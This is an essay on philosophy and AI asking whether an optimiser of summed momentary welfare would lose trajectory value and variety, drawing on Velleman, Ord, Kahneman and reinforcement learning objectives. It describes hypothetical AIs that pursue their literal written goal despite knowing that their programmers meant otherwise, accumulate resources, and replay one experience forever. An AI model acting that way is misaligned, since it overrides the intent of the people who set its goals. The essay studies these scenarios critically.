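# Whether an AI that maximises momentary welfare would lose the value of change over time

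## Momentary welfare and the value of change over time

Momentary welfare is how well things are going for someone at a single time, regardless of what came before or after. Philosophers distinguish it from how well the person's life goes as a whole. On one simple view, a life is as good as the sum of its moments. Other philosophers hold that order matters too, and that a life which improves is better, for that reason alone, than one which declines through the same levels. The dispute goes back at least to C. I. Lewis in the 1940s. It now bears on artificial intelligence because engineers often give artificial agents goals that take the form of a sum over moments. If order matters, a powerful AI system that pursued such a sum might produce a future that is excellent at every moment but lacks the value of improvement over time.

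### Two lives with the same sum

The standard example comes from the philosopher David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991), which compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, passes through setbacks in early adulthood, and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other runs downhill, from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to disasters in midlife and misery in old age. Velleman gives no numbers, but as an illustration, the uphill life might score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for momentary welfare over four equal periods, and the downhill life 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both total 20. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the uphill life better for the person who lives it, and not merely a better story.

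On the additive view, the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare at its moments. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin in which one life rises through welfare levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another declines through the same levels in reverse. Each life totals 250, so on the additive view they are equally good. If the last period of the declining life is raised from 10 to 12, the declining life becomes the better one on this view, by 252 to 250. Anyone who would still choose the rising life is treating its shape as more than a tie-breaker.

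Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, defines the additive view more loosely, as the view that momentary well-being fully determines lifetime well-being. Taken literally, this definition would also allow a formula that gives later periods more weight. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the uphill life scores 60 and the downhill life 40, even though the calculation uses only momentary welfare and its dates. From here on, "additive" refers to the plain sum, without such weights.

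Velleman claims only that a reasonable person could think the uphill life is better, a judgement the additive view rules out in advance. A defender of the additive view may reply that people who prefer the uphill life imagine the joys and miseries of maturity as deeper than those of childhood, so they are not comparing lives with equal sums, as the example requires. Velleman doubts this, and expects that people asked for a reason would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, other things being equal. But this is a prediction about what people would say, and it does not settle the matter because people can be wrong about the sources of their own preferences.

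Velleman also argues that the additive view implausibly treats a happy childhood as a permanent gain. If each of the four periods can score from 0 to 10, a first period of 8 guarantees a lifetime total between 8 and 38, and a first period of 2 limits the total to between 2 and 32. Velleman objects that the reader of a biography does not finish the opening chapters thinking that the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". But a defender of the additive view can accept the consequence and say that a happy childhood really is a good that no later disaster can take away.

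### The reordering test

Trajectory value is value that depends on the order and direction of the moments in a life or a future. We can test whether a value is of this kind by shuffling the moments while keeping each one exactly as it was. If the value stays the same, it is not trajectory value.

The shuffle tests how a standard of value ranks sequences, whether or not they could occur. No real life could run in an arbitrary order, because skill comes after practice, and a shuffled life would contain memories of things that had not yet happened.

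People who object to a monotonous future often run together three separate complaints. The first is standstill, where a flat future reaches a good state and stays there. The second is repetition, where a looping future goes through the same sequence of states without end. The third is lack of direction, which can occur even in a future that never stands still or repeats itself. The sequences below all have the same sum of momentary welfare.

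| Future | Welfare at four moments | Sum | Number of different levels | Total of first half, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1 | 10, 10 |
| Repetition | 2, 8, 2, 8 | 20 | 2 | 10, 10 |
| Change without direction | 2, 8, 6, 4 | 20 | 4 | 10, 10 |
| Uphill | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 4 | 6, 14 |
| Downhill | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 4 | 14, 6 |

Shuffling a row doesn't change its sum or its number of different levels, but it can change how the total divides between the halves. The directionless row, for example, is the uphill row in another order. Shuffling therefore preserves variety, meaning difference among moments, but it can remove a rise.

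Variety need not affect welfare scores. An hour each of music, mathematics, gardening and conversation might be worth 8 per hour to someone, and so might four hours of the same piece of music. A sum over moments gives 32 in both cases. The sum can therefore miss the value of variety, which is distinct from trajectory value. An objective that rewards variety must take account of which moments occur, while one that rewards a rise must take account of their order. Velleman treats the two preferences as separate, and says one may have reason to prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to uninterrupted contentment with the same sum, or the reverse. The argument about boredom in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) is at least partly about variety.

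A preference can depend on order without depending on direction. Someone who likes frequent changes of scene might prefer alternating hourly between music and gardening to two hours of music followed by two of gardening. Reversing either sequence, which is one way of shuffling it, leaves the number of changes the same, so it doesn't affect this preference. It does affect a preference for improvement, because it turns a life that gets better into one that gets worse.

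### Objectives that add up moments

A momentary objective is a goal that scores each moment separately and adds up the scores:

U = u(s1) + u(s2) + ... + u(sT)

Here the state s1 describes how things stand at the first moment, u is a rule that turns a state into a number, and T is the last moment. If u measures momentary welfare, then an instruction to maximise U applies the additive view.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the results of its actions, uses objectives of this form. In Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent observes a state at each time step and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Its goal is to maximise the expected return. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards up to the final step. One of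 their examples is a robot that collects empty cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. If it collects three cans and is rescued once, the rewards sum to zero whether the rescue comes first or last.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the expected return can be written using only how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. These counts contain no information about the order of the visits, so the expected return does not depend on that order.

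In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked what preferences over whole histories must be like for a sum of Markov rewards to represent them. A Markov reward depends only on the current state or step. The preferences must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a further condition about delay. With no discounting, this condition requires that if one extra step is placed before one of two equally likely histories, the agent does not care which history it delays.

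A person who values improvement will care which history the extra step comes before, and so will violate the condition. Suppose the extra step is worth 5, the two equally likely histories are single moments worth 8 and 1, and the standard of value adds one point whenever welfare rises from one moment to the next. Placing the 5 before the 8 yields 14 if that history comes up and 1 if the other does, for an average of 7.5. Placing it before the 1 yields 6 if that history comes up and 8 if the other does, for an average of 7.

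An agent that maximises the sum of momentary welfare will accept a poor start if the total is higher, so its objective is not short-sighted. Offered welfare levels of 5, 4, 4, 4 or 2, 4, 6, 8 over four periods, it takes the second, because 20 is more than 17. But it is indifferent between 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, 6, 4, 2, because both add up to 20.

Discounting complicates the picture a little. Some tasks have no final step, and a plain sum of rewards may then be infinite. The usual remedy multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes two effects. Discounting keeps the total finite, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours rewards that come soon. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. (For tasks without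 end, the agent can instead maximise its average reward, which avoids the preference for sooner rewards.)

A discounted sum does change when the moments are reordered. With γ at 0.9, the uphill life scores about 16.3 and the downhill life about 18.1, the reverse of the ranking Velleman expects from most people. But the difference comes from the date of each moment, not from whether things are getting better. Velleman makes the same distinction by imagining a politician who must choose between ten years of success in their thirties and ten in their fifties, knowing nothing else about the life. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. A strong preference would appear only if the politician learned that the later decade would complete a slow rise and the earlier one would precede a sudden fall. Isolating the value of trajectory therefore requires running the reordering test without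 discounting.

Sums over moments also appear in work on the long-run future of humanity. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of the Oxford collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025), draws a curve v(t) for the value of humanity at each instant and measures the value of the future by the area under it:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from the present to the end of humanity's future, τ

The area equals the average height of the curve multiplied by its length. Ord applies no discount for time as such, partly because there are strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live. The height of the curve can include goods other than happiness, such as knowledge, art or equality among people alive at the same time. But the framework requires value to be separable across time, which Ord assumes, so that every contribution has a date and the total is the sum of the contributions.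 This assumption excludes, for example, a theory that ranks futures by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

"Trajectory" in Ord's title means the whole path of the curve, but the path's shape has no value of its own in this framework. Reversing the curve from left to right leaves the area under it unchanged. Progress counts only through the levels it leads to. What Ord calls an "advancement" shifts the entire curve earlier by a short time δt. The gain is roughly (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt if some outside event fixes the date at which humanity ends. For example, if humanity now produces 2 units of value a year and will produce 8 a year at the end, arriving one year sooner is worth about 6 units, because a year at the final level replaces a year at the present one. If the end also comes a year sooner, the advancement loses about 2 units.

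Moving from a life to a civilisation requires a further step that is not visible in the arithmetic. Velleman ties the value of a whole life to a subject who can care about it as a whole. He concludes that a cow has good and bad moments but no lifetime welfare, because on his account it cannot conceive of itself as lasting through time. No single subject lives through all of humanity's future, so anyone who thinks a rising future is better than a falling one with the same total momentary welfare must either identify something that can fill the subject's role or explain why nothing needs to fill it.

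### Optimisers and the fragility of value

An optimiser selects whichever available option scores highest on its objective. In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, or rules for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. In Temkin's example, a rising future totals 250 and a declining one totals 252. An optimiser whose objective is a plain sum of momentary welfare would pick the declining future, however valuable the rise was by some other standard.

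The fragility of value is the claim that a future optimised for values that are right except for one missing dimension may be worth very little. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) predicted "almost nothing of worth" from any future whose guiding goals are not inherited in detail from human morals. Later formal work has examined when omissions cause such a loss of value.

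## The argument that optimising moments would lose the value of change

Yudkowsky's recurring example of a missing dimension is boredom. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future. By boredom he means the preference behind the unpleasant feeling, a desire for a steady supply of new things for their own sake. He argues that an AI system that lacked this preference but cared about every other human good would look for the best experience it could provide and repeat it again and again.

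### Why an optimiser would not get bored

Yudkowsky counts an activity as new to someone if it can still teach them something. Playing one level of a video game forever fails this test, even if the colours change slightly each time. He exempts low-level activities that support everything else, such as breathing, and high-level ones whose content keeps changing, such as thinking. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys its games because no two seem alike. Then it gains access to its own code and sees the same routine evaluating one position after another. If it lost interest in chess for that reason, it would be looking for novelty at the wrong level.

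Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved to feel bored because boredom made them explore. Humans now seek novelty for its own sake, even when it brings no further benefit, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. An AI with other goals might only ever value novelty as a means to those goals.

Any agent that does not yet know its best option faces a trade-off between exploring (looking for better options) and exploiting (using the best one found so far). Yudkowsky works through this trade-off for a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it would devote a lot of resources to finding efficient ways to gather materials and make paperclips, and it might make none for a long time. As the search yielded smaller improvements, it would shift resources from thinking to production. Throughout, it would repeat the best method it knew,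 since under its goal the ten-billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first.

A momentary objective scores each experience separately and adds up the scores. Suppose an hour of the best available experience scores 10, so a thousand hours of it score 10,000. Replacing 500 of those hours with 500 different experiences, each worth 9, would lower the total to 9,500. Many people would give up a twentieth of the total for 500 new experiences, but an AI maximising the total would not. If the new experiences were also worth exactly 10 each, the total would be the same with or without them, so any variety in the result would be accidental.

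### An excellent moment on repeat

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only boredom. It replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time, throughout the part of the universe it can reach. In another case, a mind wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. Yudkowsky also imagines an optimiser that makes genuine discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody enjoys them.

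The case of false feelings also applies to boredom. A mind could feel at every moment that it was meeting something astonishingly new while its experiences repeated. An objective that scored this feeling would give every one of those moments the highest score. It would not detect the repetition, because a momentary objective does not compare the present moment with earlier ones.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence whose goals don't include novelty would have no reason to change them, though people often expect it to notice that endless repetition is pointless. It would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had, and nothing in those goals counts against repetition. Once the preference for novelty had disappeared from whatever controls the future, nothing would be left with a reason to restore it.

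In an interview, Yudkowsky described an AI that has "everything but boredom". It takes stars apart for raw materials and builds civilisations of minds that all live through the most exciting experience possible, again and again. Yudkowsky grants that the experience would be well worth having once. In a 2023 interview, he similarly suggested that an AI that kept humans alive for its own reasons might make them relive the same day over and over.

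The philosopher Nick Bostrom also describes a loop, but reaches it differently, in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of AI that far exceeds human intelligence. He supposes that programmers give such an AI the goal of making us happy. The AI could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of human brains, but it would produce much more pleasure by copying human minds onto computers, giving them the digital equivalent of a drug, and recording one minute of the resulting ecstasy. It could then play that minute on an endless loop on fast computers, provided that the digital minds still counted as "us". Bostrom adds that the AI may fully understand that its programmers meant something else, but it would still act on the goal they wrote, which was only to make us happy.

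Bostrom's loop is a less precise test of boredom than the AI in Yudkowsky's interview. The drugged minds also lack friendship, achievement and knowledge, so someone could find the loop appalling without caring about repetition. Yudkowsky's repeated experience keeps those goods, as far as one experience can contain them, and lacks only novelty.

A future of this kind could still change in some respects. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its own reward signal would keep acquiring resources to increase and protect that signal. An AI that ran blissful minds would have a similar reason to keep building computers. With twice as many computers, it could run the one-minute loop for twice as many minds, doubling total momentary welfare. The total could rise for millions of years while no mind's life changed. Anyone who says that a future ought to improve must therefore say what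 should improve, because they presumably don't just want a growing number of identical minutes.

### Goals that end when they succeed

In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a future in which machines do all the work and people fill their time with computer games. But games take effort, so programmers write software that helps with the hard parts, and eventually it seems simpler to make the games easy. In the end, a player stares forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

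Yudkowsky argues that some goals cannot give meaning to a very long future, because it is possible to achieve them and be done. A long-run purpose should be good to pursue as well as to achieve, so Yudkowsky asks for valuations "over 4D states, rather than 3D states". A 3D state is an arrangement of the world at one time, and a 4D state is a stretch of history. Winning a race is a 3D goal if only being the winner matters. Yudkowsky thinks it also matters that the other runners are real, that the winner could have lost, and that the winner won by skill and willpower.

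Yudkowsky does not want every goal to take the 4D form. Suppose someone spends twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends along the way, and then an alien superintelligence offers them a cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks they should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any pleasure in solving the problem. Only the end state, a world without cancer, matters here. Where serious suffering remains, then, an objective based only on states may be the right one. This considerably limits the case for valuing the process, which applies mainly to a civilisation that has already dealt with such problems.

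In symbols, a 3D valuation is a rule u(s) that scores one state, and a 4D valuation is a rule V(s1, s2, ..., sT) that scores a whole history. A momentary objective also ends up with a number for the whole history, so in a loose sense it is a 4D valuation. But it reaches that number by scoring each state alone, and so it cannot distinguish effort followed by victory from victory followed by effort. Yudkowsky is asking for a path-dependent objective, meaning a goal that scores a history, or a stretch of it, and not only the moments in it. (One reader of the essay replied that memories of the effort are part of the state at the moment of victory, so a 3D valuation could take account of them.)

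Challenge depends on order, but it does not require a future that keeps getting better. A runner could race well-matched opponents every week for a thousand years and never get faster. Each race would still involve effort and a real chance of losing.

### The argument in premises

The following is one possible reconstruction of Yudkowsky's argument about boredom, which he does not set out as a list of premises. The word in brackets shows whether a premise concerns variety, trajectory value or both.

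1. A powerful optimiser brings about whichever available future scores highest on its objective. (Both)
2. Its objective is momentary, so the score of each moment ignores what comes before and after. (Both)
3. Once further searching stops being worth its cost, the highest-scoring future repeats the best moment, or the best short sequence of moments, found so far. (Both)
4. Novelty is good as an end, and a future that repeats itself contains almost none. (Variety)
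5. A future without novelty loses most of its value, however good its moments are. (Variety)

Together these premises imply that a powerful optimiser with a momentary objective would produce a future missing most of its potential value. Premise 3 holds only under certain mathematical conditions, and even people who value novelty could dispute premise 5.

The conclusion does not mention order or direction, and the boredom example cannot show that either matters. Suppose engineers repair the objective so that an experience scores only the first time it occurs. The optimiser then arranges a million different experiences, all equally good, and never repeats one. This sequence completely satisfies the desire for novelty, and it would earn the same score if it were reversed or shuffled. It would be consistent for a person to condemn the endless loop but have no preference about the order of these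 experiences.

To reach a conclusion about trajectory, the argument needs a further premise:

6. Of two futures that contain the same moments, and therefore the same variety, one can be better because of the order and direction in which the moments come. (Trajectory)

Premises 1, 2 and 6 are enough for a second argument, which is that the optimiser has no reason to choose the better order and would give it up for a slightly larger sum, as in Temkin's example. This argument does not use premise 3. Showing that the future would stay varied would not answer it, because an optimiser could lose trajectory value even in a future that never repeated itself. However, it shows only that some value could be lost. To conclude that most of it would be, a defender needs a counterpart of premise 5 for order and direction.

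Yudkowsky's definition of novelty links novelty and growth more closely. If novelty means learning, some experiences can be new only in a certain order, since no one can learn from a proof without first having the concepts in it. People who keep learning and remember what they learn also know more each year. But that growth might be just a by-product of many separate discoveries. Suppose two people each learn a thousand new things, but one remembers them all and the other forgets each one before reaching the next. Both have had the same number of new insights, so anyone who prefers the first life must care about something besides novelty. That could be growth, or just how much the person knows at each moment.

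*High Challenge* gives some support to premise 6, because effort has to come before the victory it earns. But this is only a reason to care about order within a single race or project. To justify wanting a whole life or civilisation to improve, a defender has to rely on something like Velleman's judgement about the uphill life.

### Whether the need to explore would prevent stagnation

Some critics reject premise 3. One, commenting on Yudkowsky's writing, argued that any capable agent will develop something like boredom whatever its final goal, because agents that get stuck doing the same thing usually fail. An agent that has to do science, invent technology and build spaceships must keep trying new approaches, so programmers would not need to add a taste for novelty. The critic added that an agent expanding through the galaxy would have to explore for a very long time, given the scale of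 the experiments involved.

Yudkowsky agrees that a good optimiser explores, but replies that it does so only while it expects to gain more than it gives up, and that the gains from exploring diminish. Suppose, for example, that an agent's best option so far is worth 8 per period. It can give up one period of that option to search for one worth 9. The chance of success is 10 per cent at first and halves after each failure. With 1,000 periods ahead, the first search has an expected gain of about 100, far more than the 8 given up. After four failures, the chance is about 0.6 per cent and the expected gain is about 6, which is less than 8, so the agent stops searching and repeats its old option for the remaining 996 periods. With a trillion periods ahead, a billion times as many, it stops after 34 failures, only 30 more than before.

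How long the agent keeps searching depends on how quickly the discoveries run out. If every search always had a 10 per cent chance of raising the value of the best option by 1, the agent would search for about 460 of its 1,000 periods before settling down. Yudkowsky gives no evidence about how quickly a real superintelligence would run out of improvements. The reply shows that intelligence does not guarantee lasting novelty, but not whether an AI would settle after a year or a billion years of discovery.

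The critic's own example supports Yudkowsky's position. The critic wrote that a gold-mining AI would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes. An AI that treated experiences this way would stop searching for new ones once the search was no longer useful, and it would never get bored with the one it had settled on.

Constant activity does not guarantee novelty either. Another commenter asked whether an AI could ever be sure that it had found the best moment. Perhaps it could not, but an agent in doubt may just keep checking. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it counts and inspects the paperclips over and over.

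Even a long and successful search for better experiences might produce novelty that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky pictures aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game for ever, while machines without consciousness look for a better game. An AI might also compare experiences by calculation, so nobody would live through the ones it rejected.

The critics have a stronger argument if many powerful agents compete. Yudkowsky's argument fits best where one AI has no serious rivals, and some commenters accepted it only for that case. When there are rivals, one agent's discovery can make another's methods obsolete, so searching for better methods may remain worthwhile for as long as the rivalry lasts. The future would then keep changing, but in ways that helped agents win, which might not benefit the people living through the changes.

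Exploration also has the side effect of making welfare rise over time. Each successful search replaces a good option with a better one, so an agent that maximises momentary welfare would keep raising it for as long as its searches succeeded. Its objective gives no value to the rise itself, so it would start at the highest level if it could. But someone who values improvement would still get some of it, and would lose it only when the agent ran out of improvements worth making.

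## The reply that a future of equally good moments lacks nothing

The case for trajectory value rests on the judgement that an improving life is better than one that declines through the same levels. Some philosophers reject this judgement, and others accept it but think something other than direction makes the improving life better. If either group is right, an AI that maximised the sum of momentary welfare would lose nothing by ignoring order, although it might still lose variety.

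### Goods that usually come with a rise

Hersch and Weltman (2025), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, compare two versions of Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. One Button lives forwards and the other backwards, but both get 2 units of welfare from infancy, 5 from childhood, 10 from young adulthood, 15 from middle age and 20 from old age, so each life totals 52 units. Hersch and Weltman think the lives can be equally good, and that people who favour the forwards one may be responding to any of three other things.

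One consideration is the wish to have good things ahead. After two stages, the forwards Button has 45 units to come and the backwards Button only 17, so the backwards Button has good reason to envy the other's future. But he would also rather stay at his present level than decline, even though staying level would not be a rise. If his fortunes recovered halfway through, his life would be shaped like a V.

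People also like to have bad things behind them. Many would rather have suffered something worse yesterday than suffer something bad tomorrow. Hersch and Weltman compare this to ignoring a sunk cost, as when someone decides whether to go to a show without considering the $50 they already paid for the ticket. An uphill life puts the bad years first, but so does a life with many bad years, then many good ones, then many that are merely all right.

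Finally, people want the best life they can get. If the backwards Button could trade places with the forwards one after two stages, he would end up with 80 units (20 and 15, then 10, 15 and 20), while the forwards Button would end up with only 24. So it makes sense to want an upward slope from now on, but only because it brings a larger total.

These explanations work best for someone partway through a life. Hersch and Weltman imagine a storyteller who cannot remember which Button the story is about, to show that order need not matter in a completed life. Listeners who learn that Button had fulfilling relationships and usually succeeded can already say with some confidence that his life was good, but that does not show that the missing information is irrelevant.

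Hersch and Weltman also imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange for someone who is now happy to refuse because their life would then show less improvement over time. But five years of happiness is a large gain, and a person could accept it while still thinking that improvement has some value of its own. A better test would be an offer to rearrange the past years without changing their total welfare.

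Some philosophers hold that gains in welfare are good in themselves and losses bad, apart from the levels they lead to. Hersch and Weltman reply that missing out on welfare is bad too. The forwards Button misses out on exactly as much early in life as the backwards Button loses later, so they have equal cause for regret. Their reply's main strength is that it explains the preference for a rise without adding a new kind of good. However, it targets only the claim that lives are better because they slope upwards, and leaves open whether order matters in other ways.

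### Early success and unequal moments

In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano doubt that people should prefer the uphill life. They describe two philosophers who receive their doctorates in the same year. Within a decade, A publishes a famous book and gains a prestigious post and worldwide admiration. A's later work disappoints, but the admiration continues. B struggles in obscurity for many years and becomes an international star only around retirement. Cahn and Vitrano suggest asking students which life they would choose, and whether they would turn down a career as a famous athlete because the fame would come early.

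They also argue that it is unrealistic to assume that A and B are equally happy overall. Early success brings satisfaction that lasts for the rest of a life, although it fades, while late success leaves less time to enjoy it. If A's four decades score 9, 7, 6 and 5 and B's score 2, 3, 5 and 9, A's total is 27 and B's is 19. But someone who values improvement can agree that A has the better life, because an advantage of 8 may outweigh the value of B's rise. A rise can require giving up too much welfare, in civilisations as well as in individual lives. A cure discovered in the first century helps everyone who falls ill in later centuries, so it would be perverse to delay it for the sake of a better trajectory.

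The more familiar objection is that people fail to keep the moments in Velleman's comparison equal, because they imagine the successes of maturity as greater than those of childhood. Velleman doubts that they do, but other cases in *Well-Being and Time* answer the objection better because they keep the welfare levels and their order the same.

In one of these cases, a person has ten unhappy years of marriage, divorces, and is happy in a second marriage. In the other version, the first marriage itself becomes happy after ten bad years, and the person regards those years as the foundation of that happiness. Velleman stipulates that the person is equally well off at every moment in both versions, and still thinks the second life is better, because the early efforts were not wasted. A tendency to overrate the joys of maturity cannot explain this preference, since the happy years come at the same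 age in both. (A critic could still suspect people of imagining the divorce as more painful than the stipulation allows.)

But the slope can't explain the preference either, because both lives rise by the same amount. Berg (2023), in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, describes a similar pair, in which a lazy person's luck and a hard worker's efforts produce the same upward trajectory, but the lazy person's life seems worse. So Velleman's better answer to the smuggling charge is that later events can make earlier ones worthwhile, rather than that slope alone matters. This is still a problem for momentary objectives, since the sum of momentary welfare is the same for both marriages.

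### Adding up experience

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, give a formal argument for adding up moments. They use the term "instant utility" for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is at a given moment, and ask how a record of it over time should determine the total. They avoid relying on memory, partly because of an experiment in which people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and the other for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more as the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, which involved more pain overall but ended less painfully.

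This suggests that a liking for improvement can lead people to make mistakes. But the participants were comparing memories of brief discomfort. In other experiments, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long episode side by side nearly always chose the one with less pain, so the mistake may not extend to a considered preference about whole lives.

Kahneman and colleagues start from three conditions:

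1. Adding a neutral stretch, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not change the total.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one stretch of an experience with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that these conditions hold if and only if the total ranks experiences by the following quantity:

∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v converts ratings of pleasure into amounts that can be added together. It gives neutral moments a value of zero and never gives a more pleasant moment a lower value. Under a fourth condition, two experiences must keep their ranking if both improve by the same amount for the same length of time. This removes the need for v, and the total is then the sum of instant utility over time. With or without v, the total depends only on the time spent at each level,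 not on the order of the levels.

The third condition, separability, is the crucial one. Suppose someone who values improvement scores a stretch of time by adding up the welfare of its moments, then adding half the difference between the last moment and the first. A stretch of 2, 8 scores 13 (10 plus 3), and a stretch of 6, 6 scores 12. But with an opening moment of 6 added to each, the first becomes 6, 2, 8 and scores 17, while the second becomes 6, 6, 6 and scores 18. The stretch that scores higher on its own now gives the lower total, which separability forbids. Someone who values improvement will therefore think that the condition assumes the point in dispute.

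Kahneman and colleagues admit that the condition is unreasonable if applied to activities. Whether a long walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. They therefore require instant utility to reflect all such effects. A tired walker will enjoy the walk less, so the lower rating already reflects the tennis. Similarly, if people found a repetitive future boring, their ratings would fall. But the ratings would not fall for a mind that could not feel bored, so endless repetition would not lower its score on this measure.

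The sum also requires the scale of pleasure to stay the same throughout. Kahneman and colleagues expect this to fail in comparisons between, for example, a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Calculating a total for the whole future of civilisation would mean comparing minds that might differ much more. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has separately judged experience to be a relevant standard, which they say excludes some human outcomes. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with separability and with neutrality about time. *Back to Kahneman* suggests that outcomes which meet the theory's criteria may be hard to find.

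### Accepting or rejecting uniform bliss

Those who judge a future by adding up the welfare of its moments must accept that a flat or looping future can be as good as a rising one, and they may even have to prefer a future without change. Suppose welfare cannot exceed 10. Four moments at that level total 40, and no rising sequence of four moments can match this, because a rise has to start lower. Once an AI could keep everyone at the highest level, it could make welfare rise again only by lowering it first.

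Not all the writers discussed so far have to accept this result. Hersch and Weltman reject only one argument for the importance of order, and Cahn and Vitrano think a good life requires moral conduct as well as happiness. Hedonists, who believe that pleasure and pain alone determine welfare, will find the result harder to avoid if they also accept the plain sum. Some hedonists willingly accept the result. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman coined the word "hedonium" in 2012 for an arrangement of the universe's resources that produces as much pleasure as possible.

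*Hedonium is AI Alignment*, a forum post, defends a future of equally good moments by comparing someone whose life has the usual marks of fulfilment with someone who stares at a chair in complete bliss. The post argues that the second person has fulfilment itself, almost by definition. If novelty and achievement matter only because they make people feel fulfilled, they add nothing once that feeling is complete. Critics such as Yudkowsky deny that they matter only for the feeling, since they want people to make real discoveries and not merely to feel as if they had.

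Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) is more cautious. It suggests that classical utilitarianism may ultimately favour converting the world into something like hedonium, but for the foreseeable future it recommends varying degrees of bliss that still respond to information, rather than uniform pleasure. Such variation need not involve any long-term improvement.

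Other writers reject uniform bliss for reasons unrelated to change over time. *Why I Hope Certain Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the...*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that maximising pleasure differs from maximising the number of happy lives. Someone could make this objection without caring whether the happy lives improved.

Bramble, a hedonist, argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) that a purely repeated pleasure, which feels no different from earlier ones, adds nothing in itself to the welfare of a life. A daily cup of coffee may still be useful, because it refreshes people for new pleasures. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined Porky, a man who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying sex with the pigs, and has no friends, interesting knowledge or other pleasures. Some hedonists accept that Porky is well off. Bramble disagrees, because Porky's pleasures soon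 become more of the same, whereas love, learning and art can keep providing pleasures that feel different.

On this view, replaying Bostrom's minute of ecstasy a million times would be worth no more to a single mind than playing it once. But the objection concerns variety rather than order, so it doesn't apply to a future of different but equally intense pleasures. The view also has a problem with pain. If repeated pains add nothing, a million identical minutes of agony are no worse in themselves than one. Otherwise, Bramble needs to explain why pain accumulates but pleasure does not.

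Bramble later went further, arguing in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (2018) that there is no such thing as momentary welfare, only the welfare of a whole life. If so, a life has no welfare levels that could rise, fall or stay flat. The additive view would have nothing to add up, and the preference for an uphill life, understood as a preference about those levels, would be about something that doesn't exist. An AI could still add up moments of pleasure, but the total would not be a sum of momentary welfare. Bradley replies in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* that people often talk about lives that start badly and get better, and that this seems to make sense.

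### A rising future and a flat one

Consider two futures of five periods each. In one, welfare rises through 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and in the other it stays at 5, so both total 25. Suppose the people in them also have equal amounts of hope, learning and achievement. These assumptions may not be coherent.

A future of equally good moments can still contain change if only the level of welfare stays the same. People could solve a new problem every day and enjoy each one as much as the last. What they learned would probably make their lives better, so something else, such as slowly declining health, would have to keep their welfare from rising. This example is contrived but possible.

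Learning and achievement cannot happen if the state of the world stays the same, because learning takes someone from ignorance to knowledge and achievement requires effort before success. A looping future could contain both within each cycle, but people would lose what they had learned whenever the world returned to its starting state.

Hope is harder to equalise. People in both futures could feel equally hopeful, but if they hoped for better lives, only those in the rising future would be right. Having good things ahead, the first of Hersch and Weltman's explanations, raises a similar difficulty. After two periods, the rising future has 18 units left and the flat one has 15, and we can't stipulate that difference away without removing the rise. Hersch and Weltman allow that having better things ahead might itself increase welfare. But then the rising future would have the larger total, unless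 the scores already included the increase.

Brown presents a general version of this problem as a dilemma. If the scores leave out the value of connections between moments, adding it may make the totals unequal, which would change the example. If the scores already include it, the additive view implies that the two lives are equally good and that the original preference for the rising one was a mistake.

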